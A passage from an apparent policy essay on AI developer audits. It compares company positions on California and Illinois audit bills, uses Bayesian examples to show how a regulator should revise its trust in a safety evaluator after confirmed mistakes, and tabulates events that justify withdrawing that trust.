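| California SB 53 (2025) | Removed before the final vote | Endorsed | Didn't endorse, and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |
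| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Yearly from 2028 | Supported | Supported |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's reactions to SB 1047 are weaker evidence of their views on audits than they seem. The bill also exposed developers to lawsuits, and OpenAI's main public argument was that rules of this kind should come from the federal government. Anthropic objected most to letting the state punish developers before any harm had happened, and became more favourable after legislators narrowed that power. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 isn't evidence either way, because the law that passed doesn't require an audit.

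The clearest case is Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, although others in the industry disputed its audit requirement, the Springfield Business Journal reports. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says OpenAI and Anthropic didn't join the fierce lobbying campaign against the bill. It adds that New York legislators had passed a similar audit requirement but lost it in negotiations where the industry had a lot of influence.

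OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for this, but the Illinois requirement is fairly mild, because auditors check only whether a company follows its own safety framework. This also weakens TechNet's complaint, since checking whether a company kept a specific promise is less subjective than deciding whether a model is safe. The complaint would be stronger if a framework were too vague for anyone to tell what would violate it.

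Google and Meta both argued against SB 1047 and have since promised the White House that they will hire auditors. Because these promises are voluntary, the companies can choose the auditor and what it examines. If either company later cites an audit in a dispute with the agency, the agency should ask who decided what the auditor would examine.

### Revising trust after a mistake

The agency also has to decide how a dispute should affect its trust in the evaluator. Suppose it starts 80% sure that the evaluator reports fairly. A second review then confirms that the evaluator made a mistake, such as claiming a safeguard was off when the developer's logs show it was on. Suppose also that fair groups make this kind of mistaken objection 10% of the time, and groups slanted against developers make it 60% of the time.

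Out of 100 such groups, 80 are fair and 8 of those would make the mistake. The other 20 are slanted, and 12 of those would make it. Of the 20 groups that make the mistake, 8 are fair, so the agency's trust should fall to 40%:

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4.

The same method gives the effect of later checks:

| What the second reviews confirm | Chance that the group is fair |
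|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% |
| One mistaken objection | 40% |
| Two mistaken objections | 10% |
| One mistaken, then one sound | 60% |
| One mistaken, then three sound | 88% |

The group needs three sound objections to make up for each mistake, assuming the mistakes are separate. If one faulty piece of software caused two mistakes, the agency should count them as one.

These results depend on somebody other than the agency deciding what counts as a mistake. Suppose the agency's staff judge the objections themselves, rejecting every mistaken one but also half of the sound ones because those are inconvenient. They would then reject 55% of a fair group's objections and 80% of a slanted group's. One rejection should lower their trust in the group only from 80% to 73%, and two should lower it to 65%. If they treat their own rejections as confirmed mistakes, their trust will fall to 10% after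 two, and they will probably abandon a fair evaluator.

The developer can't be the judge either, because it has a stake in the outcome. A second evaluator can, though it will sometimes be wrong. If it misjudges 10% of sound objections and 10% of mistaken ones, a single confirmed mistake should lower trust to about 55%, instead of the 40% that would apply if the evaluator were always right.

A group may withdraw an objection that was reasonable to raise. METR dropped several because Anthropic rewrote its argument or supplied missing information, and nobody had shown that METR was wrong to raise them. A biased group would probably have kept them. But when a group withdraws an objection because of private evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the company answered the objection or talked the group out of it, so the agency shouldn't give the group much credit for withdrawing it.

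METR's later work exposed one small mistake it had made in March. It had written that all five employees who gave higher answers in Anthropic's survey had changed them, but by April it knew that one had never directly answered. The error made Anthropic look slightly better, so it isn't evidence that METR is slanted against the company. If anything, it shows the danger of relying on a company's own account.

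### When to withdraw trust

The agency should decide which events will change its mind before it is angry with anyone. These are some likely ones:

| Event | Should the agency withdraw trust? |
|---|---|
| Second reviews confirm several mistakes that all favour the same side | Yes, because honest mistakes should go both ways |
| The group hid a payment, a job offer or a company's veto | Yes, even if its findings seem right |
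| The group changed a finding under pressure, without new evidence | Yes, whether the pressure came from a company or a politician |
| The group won't correct a confirmed mistake | Yes |
| Someone replaced most of its experts with less qualified people | Yes, until the agency has checked the new members |
| The group's advice is expensive or embarrassing | No |
| It openly uses a stricter risk threshold | No, because the agency can apply its own |
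| It made one mistake and promptly corrected it | No, but the agency should check more of its work |
| It warned of a 4% risk and nothing happened | No, because that should happen 96% of the time |
| It agreed with the developer | No, unless it would have agreed whatever it found |

The agency can withdraw trust from a group and still listen to it. At 40%, the agency could take away the evaluator's power to hold a model for 30 days, but keep asking for its findings and have a second team check each important one. A concealed payment is more serious because the agency would also have to recheck the evaluator's earlier work. In either case, the agency should tell the evaluator what would restore its authority, such as three sound objections in a row or a full account of its funding. Otherwise, the easiest way for the evaluator to regain authority would be to tell the agency what it wants to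 hear.
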